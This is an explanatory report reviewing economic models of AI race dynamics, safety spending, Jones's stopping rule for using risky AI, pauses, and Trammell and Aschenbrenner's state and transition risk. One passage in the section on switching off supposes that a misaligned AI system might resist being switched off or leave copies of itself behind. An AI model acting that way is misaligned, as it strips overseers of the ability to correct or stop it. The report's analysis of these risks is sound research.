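Information raises the risk because teams are more cautious when they don't know where they stand. A team that doesn't know its position might already be ahead, so it has something to lose by cutting corners. A team that knows it is weak has much less to lose, and two teams that know they are nearly level both have a strong reason to cut corners.

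However, adding teams can make the race safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength. With μ = 5 and E = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a larger race. Full information can also be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low. With two teams and both μ and E at 0.5, the risk is 67% under full information and 78% under private information.

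### Luck and disclosure

The result about information depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this rule for a race between two states. It adds a decisiveness parameter, m, which sets how much a lead improves a state's odds of winning. At m = 1, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time, and at m = 10 it wins 88% of the time. The earlier model is the case in which m is infinite.

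More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of victory more. When information is public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close race harder. If luck affects the outcome enough, the first effect is stronger, and public information is safer than private information. Disclosure increases the danger only in highly decisive races.

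The Manhattan Project illustrates the calming effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Einstein, who later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. They expect high decisiveness when a technology iterates on an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers must search widely for something that works. A regulator who wants labs to publish their capabilities therefore needs to judge which kind of technology advanced AI is.

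### More resources for the racers

Giving competing developers more money or computing power may not make them safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

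Extra resources always bring the technology sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at that critical number of competitors. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that firms with fewer competitors may use extra resources to improve safety as well as capability. In that case, limits on computing power could backfire. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

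Jensen and colleagues study the price of computing power. In their model, a developer's odds of avoiding disaster rise with the compute it spends on safety and fall as its system becomes more capable. If a developer doubles its spending on both, the odds change by a factor of

2^(α - θβ)

where α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder capable systems are to make safe. With α and β both at 0.5, doubling everything cuts the odds by 29% if θ is 2, and raises them by 19% if θ is 0.5. Among identical developers, more expensive compute therefore improves safety only when θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has measured θ for dangerous systems, so the model can support either a tax on AI chips or a subsidy.

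A moderate subsidy to a single developer can increase the danger by intensifying the race. A large enough subsidy makes the disaster risk arbitrarily small, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to be careful. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer at many parameter values but did not prove them. They also warn that the subsidy result weakens if the developer wants powerful AI soon for its own sake, since it would then keep hurrying even without rivals.

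### Agreements and leads

A single planner who learns that the risk is higher than expected can spend more on safety, but a developer in a race who does so may lose to a less careful rival. Policy therefore has to change how rivals affect each other's choices. Gilson quotes Jones calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab reasons that the danger will come whether or not the lab slows down, and that it may be safer than its rivals.

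Governments can try to lower enmity, arrange binding agreements or reduce the number of competitors. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm credibly commits to going slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. A public project that puts safety first can have a similar effect.

Export controls can also let the leader get further ahead. This helps in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leader's safety is proportional to its lead, but in other models the effect depends on how hostile the rivals are. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A later version, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), finds that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the weaker state is not very capable, the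 weaker state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Export controls that widen a lead could therefore make the leader more careful but a bitter rival less careful, because a bitter rival that is losing has more reason to gamble.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that people react to rivals more than to the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had participants race in pairs, where a safe choice moved a participant one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the chance of a setback for the winner, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants often chose the unsafe option even when the maximum was 90%, and their behaviour did not differ significantly between 60% and 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured separately,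 did not predict their choices.

Participants were much more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the full analyses, which were exploratory, the effect of race position was barely significant in one version and not significant in another. The setback harmed only the player who took the risk. People might behave differently if their choice could kill everyone, although in the race models a shared disaster gives competitors less reason to be careful.

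Competition can also favour safety. According to *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms that build products on an AI model bear some of the costs when the model is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer one. Competition among those firms generally raises the provider's investment in safety. This incentive applies to failures that customers can notice and avoid. Extinction would harm the customers of careful and careless providers alike, so they have little reason to pay extra to prevent it.

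### When a breakthrough changes nothing

Binder warns that a shared safety technique could raise the total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a similar effect in Robert Trager and colleagues' model of the trade-off between safety and performance. A breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance, but developers can respond by building riskier systems that perform better, and competition can cancel the whole benefit. Drivers with seatbelts may also take more risks, but they usually keep most of the protection because they aren't racing each other.

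Safety improvements still reduce risk if developers have already pushed performance as far as they practically can, because they can't turn the extra safety into speed. The model therefore implies, oddly, that small safety improvements help most when developers care little about safety. Among moderately careful developers, a small improvement may do nothing, and only a large one is sure to help. Modeling Cooperation thinks total risk could even rise, but only under restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

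Jones's ξ combines the technical effect of spending with everything developers do in response. If they use half of every improvement to go faster, the effective ξ is far lower than laboratory tests of the technique would suggest, and the same research is worth less to a funder.

### The safety tax

In all these models, safety increases with effort, usually gradually. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) gives a way to examine that assumption. The safety tax is the extra cost of making a system safe, as a proportion of what developers have spent on capability, and it can vary with capability level.

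Some problems need to be solved only once. After engineers had error-correcting codes, they could send clean signals over noisy lines at little extra cost. Other problems, such as computer security, return in a new form whenever the technology changes. Many have both a large initial cost and a smaller permanent one. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to start low, because weak systems are harmless, to peak while researchers are still learning how to make strong systems safe, and then to settle at a lower level. How hard the tax is to pay depends mainly on how high the peak is, but also on how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and what cost remains afterwards.

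A safety budget fixed as a share of capability spending can be too small when the required share, or safety tax, peaks. Suppose developers have spent $100 billion on capability, and $10 billion of safety work is enough to keep the systems safe, so the tax is 10%. If doubling capability spending raises the tax to 30%, they need $60 billion of safety work in total. They must therefore spend $50 billion on safety alongside the next $100 billion of capability work, a rate of 50% on new spending. A rule that fixed safety spending at 10% would leave them $40 billion short when the danger rose.

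The smooth curve also means that partial spending removes some of the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending 1.6 years' GDP removes two-thirds of the removable risk, and spending half as much removes about 42%. If the risk instead came from one problem that took the full sum to solve, half the money would remove nothing. A planner would then have to fund the whole solution or spend nothing, and a developer that cut its safety effort slightly to compete in a race would lose all the protection that effort provided.

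Cotton-Barratt doubts that capability and the tax always change continuously, and notes that some safety work may become possible only once systems reach a certain level. Other work may need time for people to think or learn from experience. If a safety method takes three years of experiments, each depending on the one before, tripling the budget in the final year won't make up for starting two years late.

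## Misalignment as a constant risk for every year of use

Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, which predates his spending model, spreads the danger over the years in which society uses advanced AI. Each year of use makes people richer and carries the same chance of killing everyone, and the model represents misalignment only as that yearly chance. The planner chooses only how long to use the AI and can't spend money to make it safer. In the spending model, all the danger arrives at one moment, and the planner spends money to prepare for it. Jones circulated the paper in 2023 and revised the second of its two models before publishing it as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024).

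### The stopping rule

Using AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate it makes possible. Humanity survives those years with probability e^(-δT), where δ is the hazard rate. If it survives, consumption stays at the new level forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

e^(-δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today and u(c) is a person's yearly wellbeing when they consume c. Being dead counts as zero.

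Suppose the AI has been running for a while and the planner is considering one more year.

1. The extra year raises consumption by the proportion g. If u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption, yearly wellbeing rises by about g × c × u′(c).
2. The extra year also brings a probability δ of losing everything, so the expected loss is δ × u(c).
3. The planner continues while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when they are equal.

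Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The usual figure of 6 for the average American comes from dividing the value of a year of life, about $250,000, by annual consumption of about $40,000. v(c) rises as people get richer because they value an extra year of comfortable life more and an extra purchase less.

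If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, g/δ is 10, and society should use the AI until v, the value of a year of life in years of consumption, reaches 10. With log utility (γ = 1), v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years. The cumulative hazard is then 0.4, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, v is 7c - 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%. That takes 4.5 years, at a risk of about 4%.

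### What the hazard rate decides

The table gives the best period of use and the total risk of extinction at each hazard rate, assuming 10% growth. The rows for 1% and 2% are Jones's, and the others apply his formula to more rates.

| Hazard rate | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 3% | 14 years, 1% |
| 0.5% a year | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% | 6 years, 3% |
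| 1% a year | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 1.5% a year | 7 years, 10% | 11 months, 1% | 6 months, 1% |
| 2% a year | none | none | none |

At a 2% hazard, g/δ is 5. The value of a year of life, v, is already 6, so the planner never switches the AI on. The planner starts only if the hazard is below g/6, or 1.67% a year. This threshold is the same in every column because Jones fixes v at 6 for the average American, whatever their risk aversion. In this model, risk aversion therefore doesn't affect whether the planner starts, but it mostly determines how long use continues.

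Since Jones made up both of his hazard rates, the answer to the first question is as uncertain as p(doom). A hazard of 1.67% a year adds up to a 28% chance of extinction over 20 years, and published estimates fall both above and below that. The growth rate matters just as much, and 10% is a very optimistic choice. If AI raised growth only to 3%, the highest acceptable hazard would be 0.5% a year, and someone who expected a 10% risk over 20 years would narrowly refuse.

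The planner is willing to gamble because of log utility. In the first column, the planner accepts more total risk when the AI is safer, because it is worth running for much longer. As the hazard approaches zero, the accepted risk approaches 63%. The top entry is absurd, since 940 years of 10% growth would multiply consumption by a 41-digit number. With γ = 2, the accepted risk never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the hazard.

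For people who are richer or poorer than the average American, risk aversion also affects the decision to start. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and would start at any hazard below 4% a year. Someone who consumes 60% more than the average has a v of 10.2 and would refuse even a 1% hazard. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, quotes Jones's worry that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poorer countries may also be more willing to gamble than rich ones, though they would have little say over a system built in California. A model with a single planner leaves out this conflict, which arises because everyone faces the extinction risk that any one group accepts.

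### Why infinite growth is worth so little

Jones's second model replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time probability of extinction when society adopts AI. Society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Jones then calculates the highest probability of extinction worth accepting, so he doesn't have to invent a hazard rate.

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones discounts future wellbeing by a further 1%, net of births, so the total discount is 2%. With γ = 2, a person's yearly wellbeing is 7 - 1/c, which is 6 today and can never reach 7. The discounted value of the future is then:

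- 325 without AI
- 342 with AI that brings 10% growth
- 350 with AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, which Jones calls a singularity

Infinite consumption adds only 25 to a future already worth 325, so it justifies a risk of at most 25/350, or 7.1%. This is half the 14% limit in the earlier example of infinite consumption, because here people would have become much richer even without AI.

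| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite growth, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

This report adds the row for 1.5, calculated with Jones's formula, to fill the gap between 1.01 and 2. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post that reworks the paper, puts people's measured risk aversion at around 1.5. At that value, society would accept about twice the risk it would at 2, but still far less than under log utility.

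If γ is 1 or lower, infinite consumption has infinite value, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly assume a γ above 1. That seems a fair reason to distrust log utility (γ = 1) here, although it means rejecting an assumption because of its conclusion. Evidence on γ comes from choices between ordinary levels of wealth, and nobody has observed how people value a 55-fold rise in income.

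The first two columns also show that the risk the planner tolerates depends much more on γ than on the form of the risk. With 10% growth, the planner accepts risks of 35%, 4.9% and 1.9% in the one-time model at the three levels of γ that Jones uses, and 33%, 4% and 2% in the yearly model with a 1% hazard. The form of the risk does change the advice, because using AI for a few years and then switching it off can be optimal only in the yearly model.

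Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, reports Trammell's point that new products may raise the upper limit on wellbeing. A person with unlimited money a thousand years ago couldn't buy modern medicine, so their life may have been worse than the one unlimited money would buy now. If AI's inventions raised the limit from 7 to 8, the acceptable risk for infinite growth at γ = 2 would rise from 7% to 19%. The low acceptable risks in the lower rows therefore depend on the assumption that AI only produces more of what people already have.

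### Longer lives

Most of that caution disappears in the last two columns of the table. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, even the most risk-averse planner accepts a risk of more than one in four.

The upper limit on wellbeing restricts the gains from extra consumption but not from extra years of life. In the example with γ = 2, halving mortality lowers the total discount from 2% to 1.5%, so a constant wellbeing of 7 is worth 467 instead of 350. With 10% growth as well, the future is worth 458, compared with 325 without AI, and the acceptable risk is 29%. Nearly all of this comes from the longer lives, since an AI that halved mortality and added nothing to growth would justify a risk of 26%.

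In slides from July 2025, Jones explains the result by saying that a person dies either from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. He acknowledges in the paper that many people, like one of Bostrom's readers, see a chance of extinction as worse than the same number of expected deaths. People with this view should accept less risk than the table shows.

In the 2023 version, putting more weight on future generations can raise the acceptable risk, which is surprising because it should make extinction look worse. With γ = 2 and infinite growth, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality is unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if mortality is halved.

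Much of that rise comes from additional people. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality permanently raises population growth by half a percentage point a year. After 500 years there would be about 12 times as many people as otherwise, and a planner who barely discounts the future counts them all. Jones checks this with a second example, in which the same number of people are born each year and there is no discounting. Doubling their lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50%, still very high but well below 91%.

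In the revised model, as Houlden describes it, people discount their own later years separately from the planner's discounting of future generations. A person who faces a 1% yearly chance of death and discounts their own future by 1% a year can expect the equivalent of 50 years of life. Halving the chance of death raises this to 67 years. A gamble with a 25% risk of death would cancel that gain, and Jones now gives the same 25% figure, even for a planner who doesn't discount future generations. His newer figures for growth alone are also lower, at 2% or less for γ = 2 and γ = 3.

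The extinction risk that a model treats as acceptable can depend mostly on how it values additional people, which is a separate ethical question. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* supposes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and that consumption becomes infinite. With those assumptions fixed, the acceptable risk is 52% if every extra person adds the same amount to welfare. If extra people add less as the population grows, it is 36% under a logarithmic rule and 8% under a rule with steeper diminishing returns.

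None of these calculations contains evidence that AI will halve mortality. They also assume that people can't get the same medical progress more safely, the assumption that a reader challenged in Bostrom's paper.

### Growth without AI, and danger before growth

In the simple model, all the growth and risk arrive as soon as the planner chooses T. This simplification doesn't affect the stopping rule. If both arrive gradually, the planner compares the same gain with the same loss at each moment and stops at the same level of consumption.

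The assumption that the economy grows only while the AI is running is less visible but matters more. Houlden lets consumption grow by 2% a year before and after AI use. With γ close to 1, AI growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual hazard, this shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 and lowers the cumulative risk from 31% to 14%. With γ = 2, the planner no longer uses the AI. Growth without AI makes less difference if AI growth is 30% a year.

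Under log utility, the new rule is

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g - g₀)/δ

where g₀ is growth without AI and ρ is the discount rate. AI now earns credit only for the growth it adds, and extinction also destroys the growth that would have happened anyway. The discount rate no longer cancels out. With the same growth and hazard as before, a planner who discounts at 5% should use the AI for 16 years, while one who discounts at 1% should never start. Jones's one-in-three gamble therefore needs a stagnant economy as well as log utility.

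AI may also become dangerous before it accelerates growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth will accelerate only after AI has automated nearly all the "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything else. An AI that excels only at software engineering, however, could help someone attack the financial system or a virology lab. Jones's example is misuse, but a misaligned system that is very good at a few dangerous things could pose the same early danger.

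The simple model's policy conclusion can change if the hazard begins even shortly before the growth. With γ = 2 and a 1% hazard, using AI for the ideal 4.5 years raises expected wellbeing by only 1.4%, and a hazard that began 16 months before the growth would cancel that benefit. Under log utility, the benefit is 12%, and some of it would remain even if the hazard began up to 11 years before the growth.

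### Pausing to make the AI safer

Houlden also lets society pause before using the AI. The hazard falls during the pause as researchers work on safety, but people have to wait for the growth the AI would bring. In one exercise, a six-month pause reduces a hazard of 1% a year by a tenth or a twentieth, and the AI then brings 30% growth. The effect on the value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%, depending on risk aversion, the discount rate and how much safer the pause makes the AI.

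In a second exercise, Houlden looks for the best length of pause when the hazard falls by 10% or 20% a year. He originally concluded that a pause is worthwhile only if safety improves quickly and either γ is low or the planner discounts the future very little. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code, which had selected pauses that were better than slightly shorter or longer ones without checking very different lengths. With the corrected code, a pause is optimal in cases where the original table has none.

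The size of the mistake is easiest to see in an example. Take γ = 2, a discount rate of 2%, AI growth of 30%, and a hazard that starts at 1% and falls by 10% a year during the pause. Solving Houlden's model for this case gives:

| | No pause | Best pause |
|---|---|---|
| Length of pause | none | about 14 years |
| Hazard when use begins | 1% a year | 0.25% a year |
| Period of use | 2.4 years | 6 years |
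| Total risk of extinction | 2.4% | 1.5% |

The pause raises total welfare by about 1%. AI without a pause adds little more than 1%, so pausing increases the net benefit of AI by about 80%. Any pause between 10 and 20 years raises welfare by almost as much.

This is much longer than the pauses of a few months or years in most of Bostrom's scenarios. In Houlden's model, nobody loses their chance at a longer life by dying during the wait, and people who are already getting richer at 2% a year don't need AI's growth urgently. Adding a large fall in mortality to the model would increase the losses from waiting. Houlden also warns that a pause is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research. If the hazard didn't fall, the pause would only delay the benefits.

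### When switching off doesn't end the danger

A constant hazard that never ends makes extinction certain. Jones's planner escapes this because v rises with consumption, so with γ at 1 or above there is always a point at which the AI is no longer worth the danger. That escape can fail. Houlden shows that if AI use also makes the population grow, the growth offsets the hazard, and the stopping rule becomes

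v(c) = g/(δ - n)

where n is the population growth that AI brings. If n is at least as large as δ, the planner never stops. The expected number of people keeps rising, or at least never falls, while the chance that anyone is alive shrinks towards zero. Few people would accept certain extinction on those terms, so the result counts against adding up expected welfare in this way over an unlimited period.

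The model also assumes that the hazard disappears as soon as society stops using AI, and that people keep all the wealth they have gained. In practice, a misaligned system might resist being switched off or leave copies behind, and other countries might keep using AI.

Suppose that stopping removes only half of a 1% hazard. Each further year of use then adds only half a percentage point of avoidable risk, so the planner should continue until v reaches 20 instead of 10, which with γ = 2 means 11 years of use instead of 4.5. But a planner who hasn't started, and who discounts at 2%, should now refuse to start, because even a brief period of use would leave a permanent 0.5% yearly hazard. If stopping removed none of the hazard, a society that had already started would have no safety reason to stop.

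The belief that AI can't be switched off safely therefore supports never building it, but also supports carrying on once it exists. Which advice applies depends on whether the hazard has already begun. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a world where some risky technology is already in use, so standing still is also dangerous.

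## Misalignment as a risk that follows the level or the speed of technology

In the December 2024 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether someone who cares only about humanity's survival should want technology to advance faster or slower when stagnation is also dangerous. The answer depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology (state risk) or from developing it (transition risk).

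### Less time at each dangerous level

Under state risk, the hazard rate is δ(A), where A is the level of technology. Each level combines dangers and protections, such as the ability to engineer viruses and the ability to make vaccines, so the hazard can rise or fall as A grows. Cumulative risk X is normally a sum over time, but it can also be a sum over levels of technology:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

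Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, the amount by which A rises each year, and 1/Ȧ is the time society spends at each level. Suppose society takes 40 years to cross a range of levels where the hazard is 0.5% a year. Crossing it adds 0.2 to X, which gives an 18% chance of catastrophe. At double the speed, the crossing takes 20 years and adds 0.1, and the chance is 9.5%.

Without such an acceleration, people would still reach the same levels of technology, and would stay longer at each. People living through the acceleration might nevertheless think it was making them less safe, because the yearly hazard could rise as they reached more dangerous levels sooner.

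Since long-run survival requires a finite X, a temporary acceleration helps only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Permanent stagnation would prevent that fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly hazard might be much lower, but humanity would have to face the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the past century again. If the world repeated that century enough times, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

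This reasoning is only about whether humanity survives forever. Over a century, the risk is 9.5% if technology stagnates at a hazard of 0.1% a year, and 39% if it moves to a level with a hazard of 0.5% a year. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology.

### When safety runs on its own clock

The result also requires everything that affects the hazard to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x. Technology grows as A = (1 + t)^k, while x, which represents the effect of protections that improve independently of technology, falls as 1/(1 + t)².

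If the hazard starts at 10% a year, X = 0.1/(1 - k) when k is below 1. With no technological progress (k = 0), humanity has a 90% chance of long-run survival. The chance falls to 82% at k = 0.5, 37% at k = 0.9, and zero at k = 1 or above. Stagnation is the safest policy in this case because protection keeps improving even without technological progress.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in an appendix that bringing risky technologies forward without the technologies that reduce risk does not necessarily lower cumulative risk. A government that subsidised larger AI training runs and did nothing for alignment research would be closer to this case than to the main model.

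### Why richer societies might buy more safety

So far nothing explains why the hazard should ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation is that people become willing to pay for safety as they grow richer, for the same reason that Jones's planner eventually stops using AI. They measure technology by the most that society could consume. Society actually consumes a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, either by spending it or by forgoing risky products. The hazard is

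δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ sets the overall scale, α measures how fast danger grows with technology if x stays fixed, and β measures how strongly a sacrifice of consumption reduces it.

While society is poor, the planner gives up no consumption for safety, so the hazard rises with technology. Once society is rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. The hazard therefore rises and then falls, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries develop.

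In this model, long-run survival requires risk aversion γ to be above 1 and β to be larger than α. If γ is 1 or lower, the planner won't shift spending to safety fast enough. If β is larger than α, society can lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending all further growth on safety. Otherwise, the hazard can't keep falling unless consumption falls to zero.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%, γ is 1.5, α is 1 and β is 2. Today's hazard is 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. The hazard peaks at about 0.17% in roughly 25 years, when the planner first gives up consumption for safety. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%.

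They then suppose that technology advances ten years overnight. Humanity avoids the next decade's hazard, which totals 0.011, and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

The gain is small because more than 90% of the risk in this simulation comes after the peak. The hazard eventually falls by about 0.4% a year, so halving it takes about 170 years. Lowering the hazard by 10% at every date would raise the chance of survival by 2.9 percentage points, four times as much as the leap would. An extra one-time risk of 1.1% from rushing AI to achieve the leap would cancel the benefit.

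The ten-year leap leaves out one effect of expected growth. If people expect faster growth, they value the future more, and the planner may start protecting it earlier. Slow growth can also be fatal. With these parameters, technology that grew as a power of time would have to grow faster than t⁵ for survival to be possible.

### The speed of progress

Developing a technology may be more dangerous than having it, for example when a laboratory makes a new virus or a company trains an AI with unknown abilities. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this transition risk by adding speed to the hazard:

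δ = δ̄ × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to the speed of technological progress, Ȧ. If policy doesn't change, the risk of crossing a range of technology is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ-1), because the yearly hazard is proportional to Ȧ^ζ and the time spent crossing is proportional to 1/Ȧ. The table shows how speed changes the risk for a range that carries a 10% risk at the present speed.

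| ζ | Half the speed | Present speed | Double the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 19% |

Acceleration therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat Jones's AI model as the case where ζ = 1 and α = -1, so that the hazard is proportional to the growth rate, Ȧ/A. Every doubling of technology then carries the same risk, however long it takes. With Jones's 10% growth and 1% hazard, that risk is about 6.7%. If growth and hazard both doubled, the planner would stop at the same level of consumption, having taken the same total risk in half the time. This no longer holds if the growth rate in Jones's formula rises but the hazard stays at 1%, which assumes that faster growth adds no danger per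 year.

Slowing down and stopping can have opposite effects on risk. If ζ is 0.5, halving the speed raises the risk of the crossing from 10% to 14%, but stopping before the crossing avoids that risk. When all the danger is transition risk, a permanent halt is always the safest path, even if slowing down is riskier than continuing at the current speed.

The real world probably has both kinds of risk. Suppose that crossing some range of technology at the present speed adds 0.02 to X from state risk and 0.08 from transition risk, with ζ = 2. At half the present speed, each adds 0.04, so the total falls from 0.10 to 0.08. At a quarter of the present speed, the total is back to 0.10, and at a tenth it is 0.21. If the two starting figures were swapped, doubling the speed would be safest.

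In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on this safest speed. They conclude that it is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Up to that speed, faster progress raises consumption and lowers risk, but beyond it society has to accept more risk to get more consumption. The safest speed can still be slower than today's, as in the example above, where it is half the present speed.

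### How policy changes the rule

When the planner can respond to danger, acceleration can lower risk even if ζ is above 1, because faster progress makes each year more dangerous and so leads the planner to buy more safety. Once the planner has begun to give up consumption, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ - 1)

With the simulation's values, the limit is 5. But the simulated planner gives up nothing for about another 25 years, and the limit stays at 1 until then, so the more permissive rule doesn't apply to speeding up technology today.

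The higher limit also depends on safety measures that cover many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a region, so its cost doesn't rise with the number of experiments. Protective equipment is different because each laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their formula overemphasises the first kind of measure. Alignment research includes both kinds, since a general training method might work for many systems, but developers still have to test each new system separately.

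### The "time of perils"

The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord have argued that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period that will end in either catastrophe or lasting safety. The curve in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is a possible economic explanation for such a period.

Thorstad doubts the claim and has shown how much depends on it. If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, eliminating this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected survival. At a constant risk of 20% per century, expected survival rises from four more centuries to five, and at 1% it rises from 99 to 100. But if the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, eliminating this century's risk adds about 200 centuries. The case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority therefore depends on the risk being high now and very low later.

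Thorstad complains that people have mostly asserted the time of perils without defending it strongly. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it, but objects that Aschenbrenner's early model ties risk to consumption instead of technology. People worried about engineered viruses or AI think the danger comes from new abilities, which could spread even if consumption did not grow.

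Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their new model is robust to this criticism. In that model, the hazard rises with technology whenever the share consumed stays the same, and it falls only because society consumes a smaller share. That answers the objection as Thorstad stated it, but one variable still represents both society's potential wealth and its dangerous abilities. An AI system could greatly increase the danger long before it made anyone rich enough to want more safety.

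The reply also does not establish whether β is larger than α. In the 2019 draft that began this work, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly. The model therefore shows how a time of perils could arise, but not that humanity is in one.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed requires a weaker assumption than this. If the world will never become safe, a temporary acceleration can't change humanity's long-run chances of survival, so a person who cares only about those chances can act as if safety is possible. This reasoning holds only if the risk depends on the level of technology (state risk) and the person doesn't care how soon a catastrophe comes.

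### Three caveats

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against using their results to oppose regulation of risky technologies. In their model, much of the benefit of faster progress comes from reaching strict regulation sooner. They also caution that transition risk can reverse the conclusion, and they expect that it would in other plausible models. Finally, they note that their policy results assume a planner who balances consumption against safety correctly.

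The evidence Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite suggests that governments are far from doing so. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that well-targeted spending of $400 billion over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. Spending about 0.06% of consumption would therefore remove 5% of the risk, which implies a β of about 87, compared with 2 in the simulation. With a β of 87 and the other settings unchanged, the planner would already be giving up about 3.4% of consumption and would have cut the hazard by about 95%. Ord put spending specifically on existential risk at around $100 million in 2020, or roughly 0.0001% of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates society's total effort, since it omits regulation and measures aimed at smaller disasters, but it is a very long way below the planner's 3.4%.

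Shulman also questions whether wealth drives safety policy at all. In a discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he objected that countries fund wars and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much they already consume. If so, growth alone wouldn't produce the falling part of the curve, and agreements between rivals would matter more.

For AI, the slides list what a person would have to believe to favour faster development on safety grounds:

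- AI will soon speed up technology across the board, so that faster AI means faster progress in everything.
- The hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or rises with speed not much more than proportionally.
- Policymakers will balance consumption and safety well.

Even then, the argument would not bear on how strictly to regulate the use of AI or whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

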